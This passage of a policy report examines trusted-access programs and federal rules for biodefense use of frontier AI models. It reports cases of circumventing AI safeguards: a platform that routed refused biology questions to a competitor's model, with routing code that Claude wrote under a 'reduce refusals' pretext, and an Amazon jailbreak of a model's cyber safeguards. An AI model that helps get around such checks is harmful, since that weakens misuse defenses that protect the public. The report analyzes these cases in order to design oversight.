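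Mythos 5.2 was the current release by late November. It is open to vetted organizations, and life scientists can apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Applicants have good reason to ask what part US officials play in approvals, because a laboratory with foreign staff or partners may need to allow more time if officials review each organization.

The model a team needs also depends on its work. On a set of protein design tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards turned off. By that measure, a protein designer might do nearly as well with Opus if the program relaxes its safeguards enough. The difference was larger on a broader test of scientific work with computers, where Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7 percent. Anthropic attributes such gaps between Fable and Mythos to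 tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so the safeguards evidently made little difference on this test.

Anthropic's laboratory results help show why a countermeasure team might want these models. The company had Mythos 5.1 design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body or on a virus, and sent the designs to two outside organizations for testing. Anthropic reports that, across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. For a Nipah virus protein, Anthropic says its best binder was ten times stronger than the best competition designs aimed at the same part of the protein. A competitor's design for another part had bound about as strongly as Anthropic's. A good binder is only the first step toward a drug.

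Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Having the model read a thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $80, plus the charge for its answers. Long automated projects can cost far more, but a funded laboratory is more likely to struggle with the vetting than with the price.

The rules on data may be harder to accept. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will leave the data in the customer's storage and run the automated monitoring there, and the customer will normally do any human review. Until the system is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data. The company mentions no such exception for life scientists, so a biodefense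 team with sensitive pathogen data may have to wait for the new system or keep that data out of Mythos.

Anthropic could tighten the restrictions again if a later model proves more dangerous. It found Mythos 5.1 more capable of helping with chemical and biological weapons than Mythos 5, but still below the next tier in its risk policy, so it kept the same safeguards. Government decisions can also affect access. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time before Anthropic restored it to some American organizations.

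Google DeepMind's tentative offer to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab includes no terms, so a team that wants to use Google's models for restricted biology should ask the company what it offers.

| Route and status | Who may apply | What the developer asks | What it unlocks | Who pays | How access can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trusted access to mainline models; open to applications | Organizations with a legitimate biology purpose | Proof of identity and authority, a described use, declared security measures | General models for approved biology work | The customer, as the refund clause implies | OpenAI can suspend or end it at its discretion |
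| OpenAI special access program; by request | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety, security and intended use | More detail on dual-use subjects | Presumably the customer | OpenAI monitors for abuse and enforces its usage policies |
| GPT-Rosalind; in use | Organizations doing advanced life sciences research | A separate application | OpenAI's most capable biology model | Presumably the customer, unless sponsored | OpenAI can narrow or revoke it |
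| Rosalind Biodefense; first participants named | Qualified developers of defensive tools, worldwide | A project with clear public benefit | GPT-Rosalind and launch support | OpenAI | OpenAI can narrow or revoke it |
| Government Trusted Access; launched, according to OpenAI | Selected US and allied agencies | An approved mission, authorized users, expert review | GPT-Rosalind and possibly later models | To be settled with OpenAI | OpenAI can narrow or revoke it |
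| Anthropic's verification program; participants enrolled | Life scientists at vetted organizations | Verification; for Mythos, 30-day data retention by default | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | The customer | Anthropic can ban accounts, and export controls can interrupt access |
| Google DeepMind in Britain; announced | The AI Biosecurity Lab | To be settled | Google DeepMind's models | To be settled | To be settled |

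### What a check on the institution can miss

Nearly all these routes treat the applicant's institution as evidence of good faith. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, shows why this can fail. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It doesn't accuse the scientists of meaning harm, and it acknowledges that the same work could lead to vaccines or treatments.

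In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' location and sent their questions through a service that kept no data. When Claude was likely to refuse, the platform passed the question to a competitor's model.

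A check on where the applicants worked might have found nothing wrong with this project, so a developer would also have to ask where the experiments will take place and who is paying for them. Even those questions might not have helped with the platform, because dozens of people whom the developer has never checked can use a single customer account. Trusted access therefore needs a list of named users and a ban on reselling that the developer enforces.

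Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. According to Anthropic, this person worked in a credible institutional setting, so a reviewer would have had to examine the project itself, not just the researcher's reputation, to see a reason for concern. Biological classifiers on stronger models restricted the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that these weak models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

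Claude had already helped with some of this work before Anthropic intervened, though the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) could suggest otherwise. A reseller with about a dozen customers used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity. Claude also wrote much of the code that the chikungunya platform used to send restricted questions elsewhere, because the developer presented the code as a way to reduce needless refusals.

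The other two cases involved toxins. One state-supported researcher used Claude to optimize venom-based molecules for effects including paralysis and pain relief. Another redesigned toxins for a national program and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. State backing normally makes a laboratory look more reliable, but it could be a concern in a country with a secret weapons program. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet program that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research, as they might in a similar program today, so an honest applicant can pass every personal check and still contribute to a weapon.

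Military ties don't prove that a project is offensive, either. Livermore's antibody program works for a Defense Department office, and a rule excluding military institutes would shut out many of the teams these partnerships are for. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, an Anthropic representative named Klein admitted that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to weaponize the chikungunya research, but found gain-of-function work by a military institution concerning.

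These cases are limited evidence about trusted access because no one involved had passed a review like the one in the Life Sciences Verification Program and then abused their access. The people involved had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and none of the biological cases used Fable or Mythos. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable, and outsiders can't check them without names. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) notes that the findings met some skepticism.

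The cases support some of the more burdensome conditions. The platform hid its users' questions by using a service that kept no data, so it makes sense to require a 30-day record. OpenAI requires applicants to describe each use in advance, which lets a reviewer compare the description with the later conversations. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, the operator returned within days and was soon using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. A verified institution would find it much harder to return under another name, so vetting is useful even if an institution's reputation reveals little about a particular project.

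### Small and foreign laboratories

Large institutions can meet these conditions much more easily. A national laboratory already has security staff, lawyers and someone who can review access every few months. A six-person university group may have none of these, and would struggle to divide sensitive duties among different people. OpenAI's special access program also requires a service agreement, and a small nonprofit might reasonably hesitate to cover OpenAI's losses if one of the nonprofit's users breaks the terms. These requirements keep out some laboratories that pose no unusual danger.

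Foreign laboratories face further limits. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations at first, and it provides no service in some regions. This may hurt biodefense, since the next outbreak could easily begin outside the United States. The scientists who first sequence the pathogen would then have weaker tools than the experts who study it weeks later. If restricted models speed up research, well-connected institutions will also gain a growing advantage over everyone else.

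OpenAI concedes part of the objection, describing its approach as conservative and acknowledging that its safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its best answer is Rosalind Biodefense, which accepts qualified applicants from any country and pays for their access. The program can help a small group with a good defensive project, but OpenAI still decides who is qualified, and the program doesn't help an ordinary virology laboratory that isn't building a biodefense tool.

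Anthropic has focused more on lowering the price of access. In August 2026, it opened 10,000 subscriptions to scientists around the world for one year. Standard subscriptions are free, and those with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at a university or nonprofit can apply and then add the rest of the group. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. However, biologists and chemists in these programs can use only Opus models, so a free subscription doesn't give them the model that the vetted organizations have.

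A smaller program came closer to meeting the objection. Anthropic offered credits for research on rare diseases until August 2, 2026, and projects likely to trigger the biological classifiers could be eligible for exemptions. These exemptions depend more on the project than on the size of the institution. Anthropic could offer the same to small laboratories that work on vaccines or outbreak detection, starting with Opus, which appears to be nearly as good as Mythos at designing proteins. Opus would still need some limits, as the orthopoxvirus application shows.

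Both companies' replies rely on the argument that one mistake could be catastrophic, while a refused scientist loses only time or convenience. This is a good reason to be careful with the strongest models, but a weaker reason to use an institution's size as a substitute for trust, given that at least two of Anthropic's cases involved established institutions. The argument also understates the harm of refusing a laboratory during an outbreak, when delay may lead to more infections.

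One practical solution is for a national laboratory or public health agency to add scientists from smaller laboratories to its own account, train them and review their use. Unlike with the chikungunya platform, the developer would know each user and approve each project. An agency negotiating its own access could ask for the right to add such partners from the start, including foreign ones, and for a fast way to approve them once an outbreak begins.

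## Deciding what the model may be used for and who checks

After a team at an American laboratory is approved to use a less restricted model, several sets of rules still apply to its project. The developer's rules cover what the team asks the model, and biosafety rules cover the organisms and toxins it handles. Federal policy on risky pathogen research applies where the government provides funding, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention binds countries.

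| Layer | What it covers | Who enforces it | Whether it mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between company and agency | The model, its users, their data and any agreed purposes | The parties, and a court if the agreement is binding | Yes, AI is its subject |
| Developer's usage policy | What customers may ask the model to do | The developer, by refusing requests or closing accounts | Yes |
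| Laboratory's biosafety and security review | Work with pathogens, toxins and modified organisms; access to secret or sensitive data | The laboratory's committees and security staff, and its funders | Not in the scope of the main biosafety rules, which concern physical materials |
| Federal policy on risky pathogen research | Life sciences research at institutions with federal funding | Funding agencies | Yes, but it leaves most purely computational work alone |
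| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Member states, through their own laws | No |

### The legal form of the agreement

A laboratory that wants to do joint research with a company can sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which Congress created in the 1980s. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and inventions but can't pay the company, and the partners can keep some results confidential for up to five years. A procurement contract is a purchase, and at a national laboratory the buyer may be the contractor that runs the site rather than the Energy Department.

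Federal agencies can also use an "other transaction", a binding agreement that falls outside most purchasing rules and leaves more terms open to negotiation. Anthropic received one from the Defense Department in July 2025 to build prototypes adapted to the department's data. It runs for two years and is worth up to $200 million. A memorandum of understanding, the form used for the Genesis Mission, usually records only what the parties intend.

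| Arrangement | Legal form | Public account of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Venado, January 2025 | "An agreement"; OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the form | OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude at Livermore, July 2025 | Commercial subscription | Anthropic's announcement and general usage policy |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department, July 2025 | Prototype other transaction | Anthropic's announcement, with the length and ceiling |
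| Genesis Mission, December 2025 | Memoranda of understanding | The Energy Department's list of signatories and some companies' descriptions |
| CAISI's testing of new models | Voluntary agreements | NIST's summaries |
| OpenAI's trusted access to mainline models | Standard terms that the customer accepts | The terms themselves |

OpenAI's trusted access terms are public. Announcements of the other arrangements give their purpose and sometimes their value, but not the clauses on logs, project review or termination that a biodefense team would want to copy. CSIS similarly complains that public plans for the national laboratories' partnerships in general set out broad ambitions but no clear operating framework. Outsiders can request the texts of the agreements under the Freedom of Information Act, though agencies may withhold trade secrets and classified passages.

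### What the developers' policies allow

OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibit the use of its services to develop, obtain or use weapons, including biological ones. OpenAI can withhold access to protect its users or anyone else, and customers can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. The late 2025 version also barred national security and intelligence uses that OpenAI had not reviewed and approved. An antibody project at a nuclear weapons laboratory might count as national security work, so the laboratory's lawyers have good reason to get that approval in writing, even if every planned question is harmless.

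Anthropic leaves more room for negotiation. Its *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example. Anthropic decides whether the remaining safeguards are adequate. When it introduced such exceptions, it kept the ban on designing or using weapons, according to *Expanding access to Claude for government*.

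A ban on weapons development can be hard to apply to biodefense work, because an agency that assesses threats has to ask what an attacker could make. If the contract permits "biodefense" in general, the developer has to decide later whether such questions qualify. It would be safer for the agency to list its threat assessment tasks and for the developer to accept or reject each one before work starts.

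### What the laboratory's committees review

American institutions that work with genetically modified organisms usually have an institutional biosafety committee, which checks that the containment suits the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires one at institutions it funds. The Energy Department's worker safety rules require its laboratory contractors to have one or an equivalent.

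In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its rules for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA to cover toxins, prions and unmodified pathogens that infect people (NIH, 2026). Each institution would also have to assure NIH in writing that it complies, and NIH would approve these assurances for four years at a time. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the agency wants to strengthen the committees while removing red tape for low-risk research. The comment period ended in October, and the draft is not yet final.

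Both versions concern work with physical materials. A scientist who asks a model about a virus exposes no one to infection, so the committee may never hear of the conversation. The draft would require institutions to report incidents including infections, leaks and exposures in high-containment laboratories, but a dangerous answer from a model would not fit any of these categories.

The laboratory's security staff check other things, such as whether a user has the right clearance and whether a document contains secrets. They may approve a model for classified data without having a biologist review how scientists intend to use it. A laboratory can easily fix this by having the biosafety committee, or a few of its members with clearances, review any project that uses a less restricted model for work on pathogens.

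### How the government defines dangerous research

Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 supplies the definition that OpenAI later adopted. In the text of the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), dangerous gain-of-function research is research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or to spread. The research must be capable of causing significant harm to society, and it must seek or achieve at least one of these outcomes:

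- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting a useful immune response or making a vaccine less effective
- helping the agent resist useful drugs or other protective measures, or avoid detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent

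The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which implements the order, broadens this definition. It includes research with a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, even if the scientists don't seek that outcome. It also covers greater susceptibility in animals and plants, and the creation of mirror organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Harms under the policy can include an "information hazard", knowledge that could do damage if it spread.

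The government will not fund research that meets this definition. It can fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which might produce one of the outcomes, after a new independent review body considers whether the project stays outside the ban. The lead scientist must attest in writing whether a proposal falls into either group. For doubtful cases, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps prepare an assessment of risks and benefits. The review body should normally answer within 90 days, and it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered.

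The policy applies to national laboratories, since it names researchers at government-owned laboratories run by contractors. Work critical to national security still needs a review but can get one within 30 days. If a project begins to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make those agents. Nextgov notes that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects.

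This is a reasonable limit for a funding rule, because most computer designs are never made in a lab and many would not work. It suits frontier models less well, because a list of changes that could make a virus resist treatment can be copied and may be dangerous as soon as it exists. The policy acknowledges information hazards but does not restrict most of the work that could produce them.

Some specialists think the restrictions on laboratory work are already too broad. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of the order but warned that it put at risk research that protects Americans from biological threats. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns about the policy from infectious disease and biosafety experts. The government answers that the policy does not prohibit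 the development of essential countermeasures. It adds in a footnote that a project's contribution to countermeasures "should be weighed" against its possible harm, so a defensive purpose counts in a project's favor but does not guarantee approval.

### OpenAI's exclusion and the unsettled policy

In a footnote to its biodefense action plan, OpenAI excludes "designing, planning, optimizing, conducting, or troubleshooting" dangerous gain-of-function research from approved uses of its models. It takes the definition of such research from Executive Order 14292 "or any successor U.S. government framework".

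The exclusion goes further than federal policy in one respect. The government doesn't prohibit a purely computational project to design a more transmissible virus, but OpenAI could reasonably treat such a project as designing or planning banned research. However, the footnote is part of a published plan, so it binds a customer only if the customer's agreement includes or refers to it. An agency should check whether its agreement does.

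The exclusion stays in effect while the government works out its own policy. The order's definition and the suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function both remain in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. Agencies were due to send institutions their guidance by November 17, 2026. NIH told researchers in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects it had identified would stay paused until it set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed no such requirements from NIH.

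The uncertainty therefore affects borderline projects, such as an experiment that carries a substantial risk of a banned outcome but doesn't seek one. That experiment falls under the July policy but may not fall under the order. OpenAI hasn't specified whether the policy counts as a "successor" or just carries out the order, and its footnote doesn't mention the "potential" category. On a literal reading, a team could use GPT-Rosalind to plan a project that the government has paused, although OpenAI could still refuse to help. Agency heads can also make exceptions to the suspension, which they must report to the White House science office but not to the developer.

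Because OpenAI's exclusion is tied to federal policy, it will narrow if a future administration narrows the definition, unless the company rewords it. A British team that accepts the clause would also work under a definition that its own government did not write and can't amend.

An agreement can remove much of this doubt by citing the definition in the July 2026 policy, stating whether paused projects are eligible for model access, and naming the person who decides borderline cases. Until federal guidance arrives, using the broader of the two definitions would delay some useful work but reduce the risk that a team loses its funding or its account partway through a project.

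### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It applies regardless of how an agent is made, so it would cover one that an AI model designed. Vaccines, treatments and defensive studies are lawful, but whether a study is defensive depends largely on its purpose, which outsiders find hard to judge.

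The treaty has no inspection body. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members must also enforce the ban at home. The United States does so through a 1989 law that makes developing biological weapons a crime, and Britain through its Biological Weapons Act 1974.

Members have also agreed to exchange annual declarations about their biodefense programs, although many don't submit them. Similar declarations could be useful for AI partnerships. If a government uses a frontier model on pathogens in a classified laboratory, other states may suspect a weapons program. A declaration that describes the work in general terms would give those states something to compare with later evidence, though it wouldn't prove their suspicion wrong.

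### One project on two systems

Suppose a team at a national laboratory asks a frontier model to rank several hundred candidate antibodies against a virus, and then asks which changes in the virus might defeat the best ones. The second question has a clear defensive purpose, because an antibody that fails after a small change in the virus may soon be useless to patients. But the answer could also interest someone who wants a virus that resists treatment.

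A team with trusted access for countermeasure work should be able to rank antibodies on a commercial service with little difficulty. Without that access, the service might refuse even this request or pass it to a weaker model, since Anthropic restricts molecular design on Fable. The developer and the laboratory can both keep a record of the conversation, as far as their contract allows.

The question about viral changes is much more likely to set off a classifier. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes training models to handle dual-use requests safely and building systems for detection, monitoring and enforcement. If the developer's staff review the conversation, a team that described resistance studies in its application can point to that description, while one that wrote only "antibody design" may lose access until it explains why it asked.

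OpenAI's exclusion probably doesn't cover this question, since the team wants to choose a durable antibody, not produce a resistant virus. It would cover a later request to plan an experiment that makes such a virus, if the result could cause significant harm. A contract could make the boundary easier to apply by allowing comparisons with variants that surveillance has already found and requiring a named reviewer's approval before the model predicts new ones.

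Both requests are purely computational, so neither needs approval from the federal review body, and the biosafety committee has no material to inspect. The lead scientist still has to keep checking whether the research is approaching the federal definition. If the team decides to make an altered virus to test the model's prediction, the committee becomes involved, the July policy applies, and the work may have to wait until the paused federal reviews resume.

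On a classified network, the team's managers and the laboratory's sponsor would approve the project. The developer would have a say only if its agreement gave it one, as OpenAI's promised review of use cases might. The model might still refuse to answer the question about viral changes, but the developer might never learn that anyone had asked.

| Request and system | Who can permit it | Who can stop it | Who can record it |
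|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking antibodies, commercial service | The developer, through trusted access, and the laboratory | The developer's classifiers or staff; the laboratory | The developer and the laboratory |
| Predicting viral changes, commercial service | The same, if the approved uses include it | The same, with a higher chance of a block or review | The same, with a flag if a classifier detects it |
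| Ranking antibodies, classified network | The laboratory and its sponsor; the developer only by agreement | The laboratory | The laboratory, if it logs conversations |
| Predicting viral changes, classified network | The same | The laboratory, or the model through a trained refusal; a classifier only if someone has installed it | The same |

The federal rules treat the project identically on both systems. What changes is whether anyone outside the laboratory can see it.

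### Monitoring on a classified network

Anthropic could investigate and ban the chikungunya platform because Anthropic ran the service. When a model runs on an isolated machine, its developer has no traffic to examine or accounts to close, and may have no employee with permission to read the conversations. Some classified systems also involve a second company. Anthropic has supplied Claude to defense and intelligence users through Palantir, a data analysis software company, so an agreement may have to specify what each of the three organizations can see.

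Governments have good reasons to keep developers out. Conversations on these networks may reveal intelligence sources or weaknesses in the country's defenses, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The users also hold clearances, so they are much less likely than anonymous customers to be criminals or terrorists.

The more relevant danger is that an authorized program gradually goes beyond defense, or that an insider misuses it. A clearance does little to keep a program within defense, and managers who support the program may not be the best people to notice when it goes further. Any remedy therefore has to include someone who doesn't depend on the program's success.

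A few of the developer's employees could obtain clearances and inspect samples of conversations at the site. They know how the model behaves and can recognize attempts to get around its safeguards. But their employer wants to keep the customer, and secrecy rules may prevent them from telling colleagues what they find. For their review to matter, the agreement has to let them suspend a project and take disputes to an official outside the laboratory.

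**Agency logs.** The laboratory can record every question and answer on its own network without exposing secrets to the developer. It would need a biologist from outside the team to read a sample, and a local classifier to select the conversations most worth reading. NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear questions suggests a way to build the classifier. The laboratory could then send the developer only an unclassified count of flags and confirmed problems. It should keep the logs well beyond the 30 days Anthropic uses for Mythos, because an audit may begin months after a project ends.

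The Energy Department's inspector general investigates the department and can demand its records. The office is more independent than the laboratory's managers and can compare the logs with what scientists told the funding agency. This would strengthen the July policy, whose audits otherwise rely heavily on statements from scientists and their institutions. But inspectors general mostly investigate events afterward, have many other duties and may need help from outside biologists, and the president can remove them.

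**Reports to Congress.** Agencies could tell the relevant committees each year which models they use on pathogens, for what purposes, and how many serious problems reviewers found, with sensitive details in a classified annex. The July policy requires annual reports on reviewed research, but these go to White House offices and need not cover the use of models. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could oversee how the policy works or write parts of it into law. A reporting requirement could be part of either approach, but it would work only if legislators had staff with the clearances and knowledge to ask useful questions.

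Agency logs matter most, because the other three remedies work poorly without them. A laboratory can start keeping logs without new legislation, and a developer can require them before delivering the weights. Adding an outside reviewer and giving the inspector general the right to see the logs would cost little more. Inspection by the developer makes more sense when the government wants a model with unusually few biological safeguards, because the developer is then taking a greater risk.

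### Companies that raise the risk and set the terms

Critics can object that AI developers' models may make biological weapons easier to build, and that the developers then offer governments a defense on conditions they set themselves. For example, OpenAI chooses its trusted defenders, and Anthropic judges the safeguards in its own government contracts. Both companies gain customers and influence from the arrangement, and neither has much reason to conclude that delaying its next model would be the best defense. CSIS observes that commercial incentives have shaped frontier AI more than strategic interests have.

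OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI and within what limits, and that deployment should reinforce democratic accountability. These principles are sound, but OpenAI can still change its trusted access terms on its own.

A better reply is that someone has to set terms now, and legislators mostly have not. Without the companies' restrictions, many uses of these models in biology would have no specific limits, because the federal policy exempts most computational work. OpenAI also left the most contested definition to the government instead of writing its own. Refusing to supply defenders until Congress acts would not remove the models from the market, and it could leave vaccine teams with weaker tools than some attackers.

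A developer's power to refuse can also protect the public from its own government. The Soviet Union kept running a secret biological weapons program after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. A supplier that can see what a program is doing, and can withdraw, provides an outside check that few secret programs have faced. It is doubtful that a company would use this power against a large customer, and if the model runs on an isolated machine, the company may not know when to use it.

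The reply justifies letting companies restrict their own products, at least until there is a law, but not letting them decide what a public biodefense program is for or whether it has worked. An agency can keep those decisions for itself by writing its permitted purposes into the agreement, requiring its consent before new usage terms apply, and reserving the right to publish results that embarrass the supplier. It can also have CAISI or another outside evaluator test the safeguards, so that the company's judgment isn't the only evidence that they are adequate.

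## Keeping access when policy or supply changes

An agency can lose access to a model even if its agreement names its purposes and reviewers. The US government restricted Anthropic's products twice in 2026, in February after a dispute over military uses and in June after it learned of a way around a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Neither decision concerned biology, but a biodefense team that relied on the affected products would have had to find a replacement.

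| Date | What happened | Who lost access | When it came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | President Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic, and the Defense Department named it a supply chain risk | The Defense Department and its contractors; the Energy Department began a review | Unclear for the national laboratories |
| June 12 | The government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every customer of the two models | Mythos 5 from June 26 for more than 100 US institutions; Fable 5 on July 1 |
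| By June 24 | The White House limited use of Mythos 5 | Parts of the National Security Agency | Unclear |
| June 26 | OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Customers outside a small vetted group | By August 4 for federal agencies |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Salem, citing The Washington Post, reports that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

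Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday in late February to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a rare label that effectively bars it from military business.

The Energy Department is separate from the Defense Department, but Trump's order applied to it too. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The accounts that Anthropic had supplied to Livermore's staff and the work on the nuclear classifier were at stake.

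Hegseth also announced on social media that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would cover Livermore, even if its biologists used Claude only for unclassified work, because its antibody program works for a Defense Department office. The announcement was not a contract rule, and the formal designation may be narrower, but a laboratory with military customers would still have needed legal advice before renewing its Claude subscription.

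Salem wrote in the first week of March, when the review had only begun. It is unclear whether the review ended the use of Claude at any national laboratory. The phase-out would have finished in late August under Trump's timetable.

Other parts of the government did not treat the order as a complete ban. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which the Pentagon oversees, was using Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary, and sources expected the next talks to cover how departments other than the Pentagon would use the model. Two months later, the administration cleared some government agencies to use Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time.

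*NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) reports that Anthropic sued several federal agencies in early March. A ruling or settlement could change which agencies may buy Claude, so a federal laboratory needs its lawyers to confirm the status of the lawsuit and the designation before it signs or renews a contract.

Some defense officials argued that the dispute showed the military could not rely on Anthropic when it needed to, which the company denied. But the government was the one that ended the supply. When a developer limits government use, the government may respond by dropping that developer everywhere, including in laboratories that never objected to the limits.

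### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, the company's program for organizations that defend important software. Three days later, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

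US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company can check the few people who handle a physical product, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of everyone using an online service. The order also took effect immediately, so Anthropic turned off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked much worse for software and data than for physical goods.

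The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

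Officials had some reason to act before anyone had made that comparison, since they could lift a suspension later but might not be able to undo the harm from a serious cyberattack. But the weakness in Fable's safeguards did not explain why vetted users should lose Mythos, which already came without those safeguards. A separate concern may explain it. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

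On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions named in an annex to his letter, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use the model without an export license. Organizations not on the list still needed a license.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, more than 18 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer than those who bought it directly.

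The model also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A team that used Fable to write software for analyzing genomes could therefore have regained access but still had some requests sent to an older model.

### How the government chose the approved organizations

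The Commerce Department did not explain how it had selected the trusted partners, according to GovConWire, a trade news site. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else. He thought the process gave officials too much power. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing a company's customers. OpenAI was in a similar position that day, having limited GPT-5.6 to a small group and shared the members' details with the authorities.

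The number of existing users the list left out is unclear. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic had expanded Glasswing in early June to roughly 200 organizations in more than 15 countries. But Reuters' source put the membership at about 100 and said that many of the approved companies belonged to it. If eWeek's figure is right, at least several dozen partners were still waiting after June 26.

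Foreign partners fared worst. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to bring back the remaining American and international members. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will have the same problem, because a promise of access from OpenAI or Anthropic can't bind the US government.

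A Commerce Department spokesman defended the process by pointing out that officials had dealt with their concerns in just two weeks. Although that is quick for a regulator, it is a long time for a team responding to an outbreak. Publishing the criteria would let public health agencies prepare their cases in advance. A standing authorization for biodefense users whom the government already trusts with pathogens would also help.

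Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much the method adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on at least the first of these. If governments adopted such a scale, users could better predict shutdowns. The proposal covers cyberattacks, so a biodefense agency would want an equivalent for biology.

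### Whether biodefense teams were affected

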